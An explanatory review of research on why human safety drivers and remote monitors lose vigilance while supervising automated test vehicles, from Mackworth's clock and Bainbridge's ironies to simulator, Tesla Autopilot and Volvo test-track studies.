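# Training safety drivers and monitors to stay vigilant while supervising automated vehicles

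## The safety driver's task and why sustained watching is hard

A safety driver sits in the driving seat of an automated test vehicle, watches how it drives and takes over when it fails or seems about to. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software designed to perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Companies also call safety drivers vehicle operators, test drivers or autonomous specialists. *Monitor* is a broader term for anyone whose job is to supervise an automated vehicle from the driving seat, the passenger seat or a remote station.

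In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Claims Journal's *Uber Crash Highlights the Odd Job of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Driver* (2018) noted that the occupation of safety driver had barely existed a few years earlier. The job's central psychological problem is much older. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, and each improvement in an automated system makes the events rarer.

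### What the work consists of

Before driving, safety drivers inspect the mechanical, safety and emergency equipment, according to the careers publisher Vault, and they need to know what the engineers want to find out that day. Cannon (2021), in *What's it like from the pilot seat of an autonomous truck?*, describes how Ruben Cardenas, a safety driver for the truck company Plus, meets engineers and dispatchers to hear which manoeuvres to test, such as merging, and then takes the truck out to collect the data. On the road, safety drivers sit as if about to drive, with their fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals, according to Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018).

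Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. Their main duty was to judge, moment by moment, whether the vehicle could handle the scene ahead, and to take over before the danger arrived. They took over by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel, any of which switched the automation off in most of the systems. When the more advanced prototypes met something too difficult, they went into a safe state, for instance by pulling over, and stayed there until the driver stepped in. They did not hand control back, so drivers had to notice trouble themselves. Some drivers worked alone and others with engineers on board, and some also recorded data, helped with debugging or maintained hardware.

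Working hours have varied considerably. In 2018, Claims Journal reported that eight-hour shifts were typical. Axios reported that year that companies usually limited time in the driving seat to about two hours, with two crew members taking turns. The people Chu and colleagues interviewed in 2022 seldom drove for more than an hour at a stretch. The NZ Herald quoted an advertisement in which the transport company Transdev sought someone "able to sit still for long periods of time" to operate a vehicle alone for six to eight hours a day, five days a week.

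### How it differs from other ways of supervising a vehicle

A manual driver whose attention lapses for a few seconds drifts in the lane, notices and corrects. A safety driver gets no such reminder, because the system holds the lane whether or not anyone is watching. The safety driver must also predict both the traffic and the vehicle, which changes with every software update. One safety driver told Chu and colleagues that engineers give only a rough idea of what a new version does and do not know when it might malfunction. Of the 26 safety drivers interviewed, 24 said that supervising took much more attention than driving.

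SAE International (2021), an engineering society, sorts vehicle automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, which help distinguish a safety driver's task from the use of consumer driver assistance. Up to Level 2, the features support a human driver, who must watch the road throughout. Level 2, or partial automation, steers and controls speed at the same time. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, whereas a Level 4 system handles its own failures but works only under limited conditions. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the same standard, explains that the levels depend on the roles the design gives to the driver and the system. A Level 4 prototype therefore remains Level 4 even while an employee watches it every second, because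 the finished product is designed to run without a watcher, although testing requires one.

Private users of partial automation do similar watching in very different circumstances. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who use Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Level 2 system. Private users choose when to switch the system on, use it for trips they wanted to make anyway, and can leave it off when they are tired. Safety drivers work shifts and follow a test plan, but unlike private users, they have an employer who can train them, test them before they start and limit their hours at the wheel.

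Remote monitors usually watch more vehicles than safety drivers do and have more time to respond. In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), experienced drivers watched between three and nine simulated cars on control-room screens and decided when a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five. With three, some intervened too often, and with nine their performance dropped considerably. They took 13 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 180 metres. This kind of oversight can therefore help a vehicle that has stopped because its software cannot work out how to proceed, but it cannot prevent a collision two seconds away. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), which deals with prototype automated vehicles, covers only test drivers inside the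 vehicle. It excludes Level 1 and 2 features, as well as remote driving, which it considers too poorly understood for even preliminary advice.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

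Mackworth built a test that reproduced the tedium of watching a radar screen with a much simpler display. For two hours, an observer watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background. The observer had to report each double jump, which happened about 12 times in half an hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for tank crews. Later experimenters found the same pattern with many other tasks. The full decline usually occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a fall in the detection of rare signals, or a slowing of responses to them, as time on watch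 goes on.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of experiments, report that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or even eliminate it. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Mackworth's observers had about 24 signals an hour to detect. In *A temporal analysis of safety drivers taking back control*, Corcoran, McGehee and Noonan (2019) converted the mileage figures that Waymo released for 2018 into hours and found that 150 to 250 hours, or 19 to 31 eight-hour shifts, typically passed without a takeover request. Mackworth's observers therefore received signals several thousand times as often as Waymo's safety drivers received takeover requests. The comparison is rough, because a street offers far more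 to look at than Mackworth's dial, and safety drivers attend to many small oddities that never lead to a takeover request.

It is unclear how far the laboratory result applies to the road. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish the low-intensity watching of an empty highway from the continuous processing that rush-hour city traffic demands, and use the word vigilance only for the first. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's objection that the decrement is largely a product of experiments that impose a pointless watching task on people. One study of mammogram readers, whose task has a clear purpose, found no loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that the decline does appear in automated driving and military surveillance, but concede that the smooth curve describes group averages and that few individuals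 follow it.

The Chinese safety drivers' accounts fit Hancock's view. Few of them reported any loss of attention, and some said that their focus sharpened as a drive went on. Chu and colleagues suggest that this was because the drivers worked stints of an hour or less, city streets were unpredictable, and their own safety was at risk. They also acknowledge that the drivers may have been reluctant to admit to neglecting their duty. Self-reports of attention are weak evidence in any case, because people have difficulty noticing that their minds have wandered.

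### Too little stimulation, or too much effort

Researchers have two main, opposing explanations for the decrement. According to the underload account, the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so they get bored, watch mechanically and start thinking about other things. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported more stray thoughts as the task went on, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) applies this account to partial automation on highways, where traffic is light, scenery is sparse and the driver rarely needs to act.

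According to the depletion account, keeping attention on a scene in which nothing happens takes continuous effort, which uses up a limited capacity faster than it recovers. Experiments support this account, since more demanding tasks produced steeper declines in performance and sleep loss made the declines worse. However, nobody has managed to define this capacity. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that the brain's energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working at a task or resting, which makes it hard to think of the capacity as a supply of energy that runs out.

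Giving safety drivers an extra task should help if their attention lapses because they have too little to do, but it will tire them further if the cause is depletion. The evidence suggests that extra demand helps only within a narrow range. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance fell under both low and high mental load and held steady in between, although other work has not always reproduced the result. The National Academies review reports that added mental demand helps only up to a rather low level. One compromise theory holds that attentional capacity stays constant while the person's control over it weakens, so that attention returns to daydreaming, its default. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings. Rest makes sense under all of these explanations, but the case for in-car tasks depends on underload being the cause.

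### Kinds of inattention

A safety driver can miss a hazard for reasons that look alike from outside and call for different treatment.

| State | What it is | What brings it on | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Poorer or slower detection of rare signals as the watch goes on | Time on task | Short stints, breaks, feedback |
| Automation complacency | Checking the system less than its possible failures warrant | A long run of reliable performance | Knowledge and experience of how the system fails |
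| Passive fatigue | Tiredness from a monotonous task that demands little | Quiet roads and nothing to do | Activity, conversation, a change of task |
| Sleepiness | Pressure to fall asleep | Short sleep, long waking, time of day | Sleep, and shifts that leave room for it |
| Deliberate distraction | Choosing to attend to something else, such as a phone | Boredom, opportunity, confidence in the vehicle | Rules, a second person, cameras |

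Complacency and passive fatigue reinforce each other, but each occurs without the other often enough that the distinction matters. Complacency depends on what the driver believes about the vehicle, so it can be at its worst in the first minute of a well-rested driver's shift, and a coffee break will not change that belief. Passive fatigue can build up even in a driver who knows the system's limits. To study it, *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) had participants sit idle in an automated vehicle on monotonous laps and told them not to talk to the safety driver, since conversation might have relieved the tiredness under study.

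The eight operators of a driverless shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden, were rarely sleepy but often failed to look where they should. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) reports that over two months, 27 per cent of their shifts followed less than six hours of sleep, yet sleepiness ratings reached the "sleepy" range in only 1 per cent of shifts. The researchers had earlier recorded where operators looked during the first and last hours of one shift. Operators omitted 21 per cent of the looks the situation called for to the left, 38 per cent of those to the right and 58 per cent of those to the rear. The sample is small and the bus averages only about 13 km/h, but a manager who screened these operators for sleepiness alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

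### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied the vigilance findings to people who monitor automatic machinery, using examples from process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody could automate and must also check that the automatic system is working. She took Mackworth's work to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Reliable automation therefore leaves the operator with a task people do poorly. She concluded that an alarm must do the monitoring, then asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

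Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use, and an operator usually has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. The operator also needs to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process, whereas a safety driver whose mind has wandered may have a second or two.

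Bainbridge was sceptical of some obvious remedies. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificially raising the failure rate, to give operators more to detect, would teach them to distrust the system. She preferred a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was not possible. She also favoured training in general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

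The half-hour limit overstates Mackworth's findings, because his observers got worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge's paper represents, objects to treating human variability as a liability to remove or control, when few of the field's own solutions would work without it. Safety drivers are a good example, since they are on board largely to cope with what the engineers did not foresee. Neither point refutes Bainbridge's argument, because a person has to notice an unforeseen event before coping with it.

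### What a missed signal can mean

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be perceiving them less well or have become less willing to respond. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers began using in the early 1960s, uses a few quantities to distinguish between these explanations.

- The *hit rate* is the share of real signals to which the watcher responds. For a safety driver, it is the share of situations needing a takeover in which one occurs.
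- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events to which the watcher responds, such as takeovers when the vehicle would have coped.
- *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the watcher tells signals from harmless events: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms). The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64.
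- The *response criterion* is the strength of evidence that the watcher requires before responding. One way to express it is −z(false alarms), its distance above the average harmless event.

Suppose that hits fall from 90 to 70 per cent during a watch.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| Later, false alarms steady | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 1.64 |
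| Later, false alarms also lower | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 2.33 |

If the false alarm rate has held steady, the watcher's criterion for responding has not changed, but sensitivity has dropped by about a quarter, so the watcher has become worse at telling danger from normal conditions. If false alarms have fallen to 1 per cent, sensitivity is almost unchanged, and the watcher has mainly become less willing to respond and lets doubtful cases pass.

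A third possibility is that the watcher was not always looking. If someone performs exactly as they did at the start whenever they are attending, but attends only 78 per cent of the time, their hit rate is 70 per cent and their false alarm rate is 3.9 per cent. The resulting d′ of 2.29 suggests a loss of sensitivity, even though the person's eyes and judgement are as good as ever.

Researchers have argued for 60 years about which of these changes dominates. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to a shift in criterion. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Critics replied that many observers make almost no false alarms to begin with, so their false-alarm rate has no room to fall, and a stricter criterion then looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think they don't justify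 dismissing sensitivity losses altogether. They also describe a plausible cause of the shift in criterion. People start a watch expecting more signals than come, and gradually match their rate of response to what they experience. For the same reason, a safety driver whose vehicle hardly ever fails could become reluctant to intervene, even without being tired.

Training should depend on whether a driver has poor sensitivity or is reluctant to respond. Drivers with poor sensitivity need practice in recognising the early signs of a failure, or rest if the problem appears only late in a shift. Reluctant drivers need different instructions and expectations, which companies already influence, sometimes in the wrong direction. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the company wanted staff to be less sensitive about takeovers, so that engineers could see how the vehicle would react. Another driver's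 manager insisted on taking over at the first sign of anything wrong, and Axios reported that the developer Argo AI had a similar "no heroes" policy. Practice with frequent signals may also help. The National Academies review cites several studies in which people who had trained that way did better later, even when signals had become rare. A looser criterion leads to more unnecessary takeovers and less test data. Neither kind of training corrects the problem if the driver was looking elsewhere.

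A company cannot tell these cases apart by counting only the hazards its drivers missed. It also has to count unnecessary takeovers and check where the drivers were looking.

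## How detection changes with time in supervised automated driving

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) built a task similar to Mackworth's dial-watching task into a driving simulator to find out whether detection also declines behind the wheel.

### Greenlee's simulator experiments

Twenty-two young adults each spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and held its speed by itself. Most of the other cars stopped at intersections along the road were in safe positions, but some stuck out into the participant's lane, and the automation could not detect those. The participant's only job was to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw a car sticking out into their lane.

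Participants detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a release by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also tended to react more slowly, and in questionnaires afterwards described the monitoring as difficult and stressful. Their false-alarm rate stayed level, so they had not just become more reluctant to press the button. They had either got worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones or stopped looking for part of the time.

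Rice University's *Warning* (2019) summarises a second experiment, in which the same researchers varied how much participants had to inspect. Sixty licensed drivers, students with an average age of just under 20, did nearly the same task. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight rural road in fog. Each stopped car came into view about 53 metres ahead and vanished from the display a third of a second later. Hazardous cars protruded 38 centimetres into the lane. Half the participants passed a car every two seconds and the other half every four seconds. Within each half, the cars alternated between left and right for some people and appeared on a random side for others. About one car in 19 was a hazard, and the busier drive contained 64 hazards among 1,200 cars. The experimenters took away phones and watches beforehand and did not reveal how long the drive would last.

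Detection accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over the 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes, detection was at best about 88 per cent, so people who were fresh, had just practised and had nothing else to do still missed roughly one hazard in eight. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods, and later changes were too small to be statistically reliable. Limiting stints to an hour may prevent a good deal of fatigue, but it would not prevent this decline, which is largely over within 20 minutes.

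False alarms also fell this time. Participants had become less sensitive to the difference between safe and dangerous cars and had adopted a stricter criterion for pressing the button. The practice drive may have contributed to the stricter criterion, because one car in ten was a hazard during practice and participants had to lower their expectations afterwards. Lower expectations are less likely to explain the loss of sensitivity, because they should not make the two kinds of car harder to tell apart.

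Participants detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster or from an unpredictable side. The researchers concluded that the task overloads people rather than boring them, and suggested lightening it, for example with enforced breaks. Their evidence is incomplete, because if demand wears people out, detection should also have declined more steeply over time in the harder conditions. On average it did, but with only 15 people in each group the difference could have been due to chance. Judging a car every two seconds is also more like inspecting goods on a conveyor belt than supervising a vehicle on a quiet highway, so overload in the simulator may not carry over to a job that consists mostly of waiting.

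On average, participants rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration above the midpoint of the scale, and every group was more distressed after the drive than before it. Performance differed between the easy and hard conditions, but the ratings did not. People may therefore fail to notice when monitoring has become too demanding, and drivers may mistakenly tell a manager who asks that they are coping.

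Neither experiment included manual driving, so neither could show how much of the decline came from supervising automation and how much from 40 monotonous minutes on the road. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) compared the two kinds of driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a UK Department for Transport evidence review, reports that vigilance fell in both conditions but fell further with automation. Towards the end of the automated drive, participants increasingly reported hazards that were not there, while manual drivers' false alarms became rarer. Some of the decline therefore also occurs in manual driving, and supervising automation makes it worse.

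### Reaction tasks, brain activity and sudden failures

Much of the other research lacks a manual comparison too. Of the 20 articles that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, ten included manual driving. Two of the 20 covered driving on real roads, and no drive lasted longer than an hour.

Some of these studies used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Alpha waves, which repeat 8 to 12 times a second, tend to strengthen as attention to the outside world weakens. The P300, a brief response to an infrequent stimulus, shrinks when a person pays less attention to the stimulus. A selection of studies from McWilliams and Ward's review shows how much the methods and results vary.

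| What researchers measured | People and length of drive | Manual comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a vibration, on a real highway | 22 people, 60 minutes | Yes | Slower with automation, and slower still in the second half |
| P300, in a simulator | 20 people, 5 minutes | Yes | Smaller with automation |
| Alpha waves, in a simulator | 25 people, 10 minutes | No | Stronger as vigilance declined |
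| Spotting red cars, in a simulator | 22 people, 40 minutes | No | No significant change in reaction time |
| Avoiding a parked van that pulls out, in a simulator | 168 people, 10 or 30 minutes | Yes | Slower with automation |
| Reaction to two critical events, in a simulator | 30 people, 20 minutes | Yes | No significant difference |

The reaction tasks may partly hide the decline they are meant to measure, because responding to a light or a vibration every so often gives the driver something to do and could prevent the underload under study. Even so, *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline measured with such a task on public roads. Participants drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, each both manually and with Level 2 automation. According to the journal's *Preface to the Special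 Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*, vigilance declined more with the automation on, and the extent of the decline varied significantly from car to car. The design of the system therefore matters too, and a result from one vehicle may not hold in another.

Experiments with a single failure come closer to the safety driver's situation. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* defines a "silent failure" as one in which the automation stops driving safely without alerting the person in the seat. If this happens only once, at the end of an uneventful drive, participants have had no earlier failures to keep them on guard. But each participant supplies only one response, so researchers cannot follow an individual's decline over time and must compare large groups. This helps to explain why the study with 168 participants found a difference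 and the one with 30 did not. A slow response to the van also does not prove a vigilance decrement, because even a fully alert person supervising automation may need time to move a foot back to the brake and work out what the car is doing.

EEG can track a decline in attention without giving drivers an extra task. *Mind the road*, a simulator study with a new mobile EEG system, found that alpha activity and the proportion of time drivers' eyes were closed were higher during automated driving than manual driving. Both measures rose over time in both conditions. The EEG changes reached significance earlier than the behavioural ones, so drivers' attention had probably begun to slip before it showed in how they drove. However, similar brain activity can accompany either fatigue or mind-wandering, and McWilliams and Ward found that researchers often disagreed about which they had recorded.

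### Fatigue on test tracks and motorways

An experiment in Stuttgart separated the effect of automation from the effect of being told to supervise it. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, in which 23 adults with no experience of automated vehicles used a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a two-kilometre test loop. Each spent 17 minutes driving manually, 17 supervising the car as a Level 2 system and 17 riding in it as a Level 3 system. For the Level 2 ride, the researchers told participants to watch constantly and intervene if the car failed. For the Level 3 ride, they told participants that the car would alert them before they needed to take over.

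Participants reported less mental workload at Level 3 than in either of the other conditions. They also felt sleepier than when driving manually and had stronger alpha activity. Figalová and colleagues found no difference in workload or brain activity between Level 2 and manual driving. This is encouraging for safety drivers, who receive instructions like those for the Level 2 ride however advanced their vehicle is. Knowing that nobody else would catch a failure may have been enough to keep participants mentally engaged. But the researchers did not test whether participants would have noticed a failure, and 17 minutes is too short to show what happens later in a shift.

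On longer drives, supervising automation can make drivers sleepier than driving manually. The Department for Transport describes a 90-minute test-track study, split into two 45-minute halves, that found more drowsiness with Level 2 automation than with manual driving. A Dutch road study found no difference in sleepiness, but it had only 16 participants, who drove for ten minutes at a time. On a Swedish motorway, automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night and had little or no effect by day, so night shifts need particular care. The title of another study, *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*, describes the likely mechanism. Steering helps a tired person stay alert, and when the car takes over the steering, the existing tiredness begins to show.

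### The MIT study of Tesla drivers

The best-known contrary evidence comes from people using automation on their own journeys. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) analysed a large collection of recordings from Teslas with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, and concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance". The recordings came from a wider project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which observed some people for more than a year in their own cars and others for a month in cars that MIT owned (*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, 2017).

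Drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 per cent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have ended in a crash. Several people coded each situation until they agreed, and they also judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles and breaks down the responses in 8,682 situations, a slightly lower count. Drivers acted before the danger developed in 90.6 per cent of these situations and responded quickly once it had in another 4.5 per cent. The coders put the remaining 4.9 per cent in an "other" category and found no slow responses or missed hazards.

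These figures measure something different from Greenlee's hit rate. The researchers define functional vigilance to include the ability both to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to let the automation drive, so a driver who turns Autopilot off before a difficult junction counts as vigilant. Greenlee's participants could not choose when to use the automation, and they could not anticipate hazards, because each one came out of the fog and was gone in a third of a second.

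The coding method also limits what zero missed hazards can mean, because the researchers started from disengagements. If a driver looked away for ten seconds while Autopilot stayed on and nothing went wrong, the lapse was not counted, and neither was a hazard that the driver overlooked but the car handled. Only a collision or a near miss would have exposed such inattention, and the data contained no crashes. The study therefore shows that drivers usually acted in good time during disengagements, but not how often they would have missed a failure at a random moment.

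In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, Edward Niedermeyer also objects to the choice of participants, Tesla owners whom the MIT team recruited through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. He argues that enthusiasts from such forums, some of whom own Tesla shares, would want Autopilot to look safe and would drive accordingly. He discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this affected his view of the work. His point about recruitment is still reasonable, although it is hard to believe that owners could keep performing for the cameras for more than a year.

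Fridman and colleagues acknowledged that their drivers were unusually interested in technology and included no high-risk groups such as teenagers, and that problems might emerge over longer periods. They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections had helped keep drivers vigilant, since those who had seen it fail, or had tried it in places it was not built for, knew what to watch for. Niedermeyer replies that this vigilance should fade as software updates improve the system.

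A later MIT analysis of where drivers looked was less favourable. It covered 290 occasions on which drivers turned Autopilot off themselves. InsideEVs reports that they had looked away from the road more with Autopilot on and made fewer glances related to driving. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because drivers can look away more often on easy stretches and still return their attention to the road before most of the difficult ones. How they would cope with a failure on an easy stretch remains unknown.

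### The British evidence review

The Department for Transport's 2026 review covers 59 studies of Level 2 systems, 30 of them from real-world driving. Overall, it finds that drivers are less attentive, less vigilant and more tired with automation than without it. In one American study, however, Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89 per cent of the time with Autopilot on. This suggests that phones and scenery rarely drew their eyes away, but it is weaker evidence that they would detect hazards, since some drivers crash while looking straight at the hazard.

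The evidence on engagement and workload conflicts. Several studies found that drivers were as engaged with Level 2 automation as without it. All of these studies took place on real roads with people who had never used the system. The studies that found less engagement relied on drivers' own reports, used both roads and simulators, and included people with varying experience. Most studies found little or no difference in workload from manual driving, while others found that automation raised or lowered it. Every study that found no difference in workload was an on-road experiment.

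The reviewers suggest that real danger keeps people engaged in a way that a simulator cannot, and that newcomers pay attention because the technology is novel. Results also depend on the measure used. In one road study, drivers rated their workload with automation as equal to or lower than in manual driving, but objective measures showed that their mental effort had gone up, so questionnaires alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

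Both suggestions concern short-term effects, since novelty wears off and the sense of danger may too if nothing happens for months. The review cites a study in which six weeks of practice with Level 2 cars lowered drivers' workload on simple roads but not on a curved mountain highway. Whether lower workload helps depends on what drivers do with their spare attention. In a separate study of everyday driving, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else at the wheel with the system on as when they drove manually.

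### What could reconcile the results

No single difference between the studies accounts for their disagreement, but several together help explain it. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared published experiments on driving vigilance with the classic laboratory work and found little overlap between the tasks, as well as major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and road studies. People who did well in one kind of study were often doing a different task from those who did badly in another.

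McWilliams and Ward warn that frequent critical events can keep participants alert, so most experiments may underestimate how much detection declines in a mature test vehicle. Greenlee's second experiment contained 48 or 96 hazards an hour, and the MIT drivers met at least one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot, or four or five an hour at highway speed. Takeover requests in Waymo's test vehicles were far rarer. Yet even with such frequent hazards, Greenlee's participants got worse at detecting them, probably because they also had to inspect and dismiss about 18 harmless cars for each dangerous one. A busy city street may combine both problems, with a lot to check and almost nothing that needs action.

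Tesla drivers chose when to use Autopilot and drove nearly two-thirds of their miles manually, so their record on Autopilot covers the conditions in which they felt able to supervise it. A safety driver follows a test plan, which may send the vehicle to places where engineers expect it to struggle.

Autopilot's faults regularly reminded its users that they were needed. A safety driver gets plenty of these reminders in an early prototype but very few in a nearly finished vehicle, so the MIT result is better evidence about the early stage of a test programme than about the late one. According to The Drive, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has blamed complacency in experienced users for nearly all serious accidents with the system. If he is right, a company cannot assume that a driver with a long clean record needs less supervision than a recruit.

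Greenlee's students took part for course credit and could not get hurt, whereas the Tesla drivers were risking their own lives and cars. Paid monitors also have good reasons to be careful. In the wider MIT project, the researchers checked the driving records of people who borrowed cars and trained them more thoroughly than a dealer trains a buyer. Niedermeyer considers this a flaw because ordinary owners receive no such preparation, but it also makes these volunteers more like safety drivers than ordinary owners are.

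The volunteers in these studies did not do the job for whole shifts, week after week. The longest drive in McWilliams and Ward's review lasted an hour, and many of the road experiments used people new to automation. Paid monitors might do better than these volunteers because of their training, or worse because of the hours and the monotony. A company cannot infer from a 40-minute test of newcomers how well its drivers will be watching in the seventh hour of a shift, or in their sixth month on a vehicle that hardly ever fails.

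## The Volvo test-track experiments on drivers who watched and still crashed

Greenlee's participants failed to pick out hazards they saw for a third of a second, but drivers in experiments by Volvo Cars researchers looked straight at an obstacle in their lane for several seconds. Some still drove into it (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed video of 76 of these drivers to establish what each did in the seconds before hitting or passing the obstacle.

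### The drive and the obstacle

Participants sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg and followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A driver in the back seat controlled the XC90 with a second steering wheel and set of pedals, which the participants could not see, so the car appeared to steer and keep its distance by itself. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers study how people behave with automation that is more reliable than any they can build.

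The researchers told participants to supervise the car continuously and to intervene whenever necessary. They explained the system's limitations, including that it might not handle potholes or objects in the lane, and said that participants could override it at any time by steering or braking. Sixteen people received these instructions in writing, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training.

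A test leader, also in the back seat, watched each participant's eyes on video. If someone looked away for too long or too often, the test leader triggered a message on the instrument display telling them to watch the road. Participants who ignored it got a stronger reminder that added, for example, a sound or a red icon. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a message after five seconds with their hands off it and a sound after ten.

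At the end of the half hour, the cars came over a crest and participants could see an object in their lane, about 206 metres, or 11 seconds, ahead. The object was a garbage bag for 46 participants and an inflatable car for the other 30. The lead car soon hid it again, then suddenly changed lanes when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The XC90 did not brake, swerve or give a warning.

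### What the drivers did

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (27.6 per cent) hit the object. This is commonly cited as 28 per cent, though some later papers round it up to a third. The margin of error for a sample of this size is roughly ten percentage points either way.

All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that all but one also showed surprise, for instance by craning their neck. They typically did so about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, around the time the lead car hid it again. Most of the drivers who crashed would probably have scored a hit on Greenlee's button-press test.

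A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the steering wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. All 55 who avoided the object had their hands on the wheel and had started steering at least a second before they reached it. Six of them also braked.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no detectable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with the requirement crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it. Sixty of the drivers had classroom training, and half of those had to hold the wheel. The median driver in that half began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median driver in the other half. Holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but that helps only if the driver has decided to steer.

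### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers crashed because they expected the car to deal with the object. When questioned afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. 77 per cent said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Most drivers who avoided the object had been unsure whether the car would act or had not expected it to.

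Participants also rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. The two groups showed surprise at nearly the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers began steering 1.9 seconds before it, or about 37 metres away at 70 km/h, while the high-trust drivers began only 1.1 seconds before it, or about 21 metres away.

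Noticing the object earlier did not lead to earlier steering either. Among the classroom-trained drivers, those who encountered the inflatable car showed surprise two seconds sooner than those who encountered the bag, but Pipkorn and colleagues found no significant difference in when the two groups began to steer.

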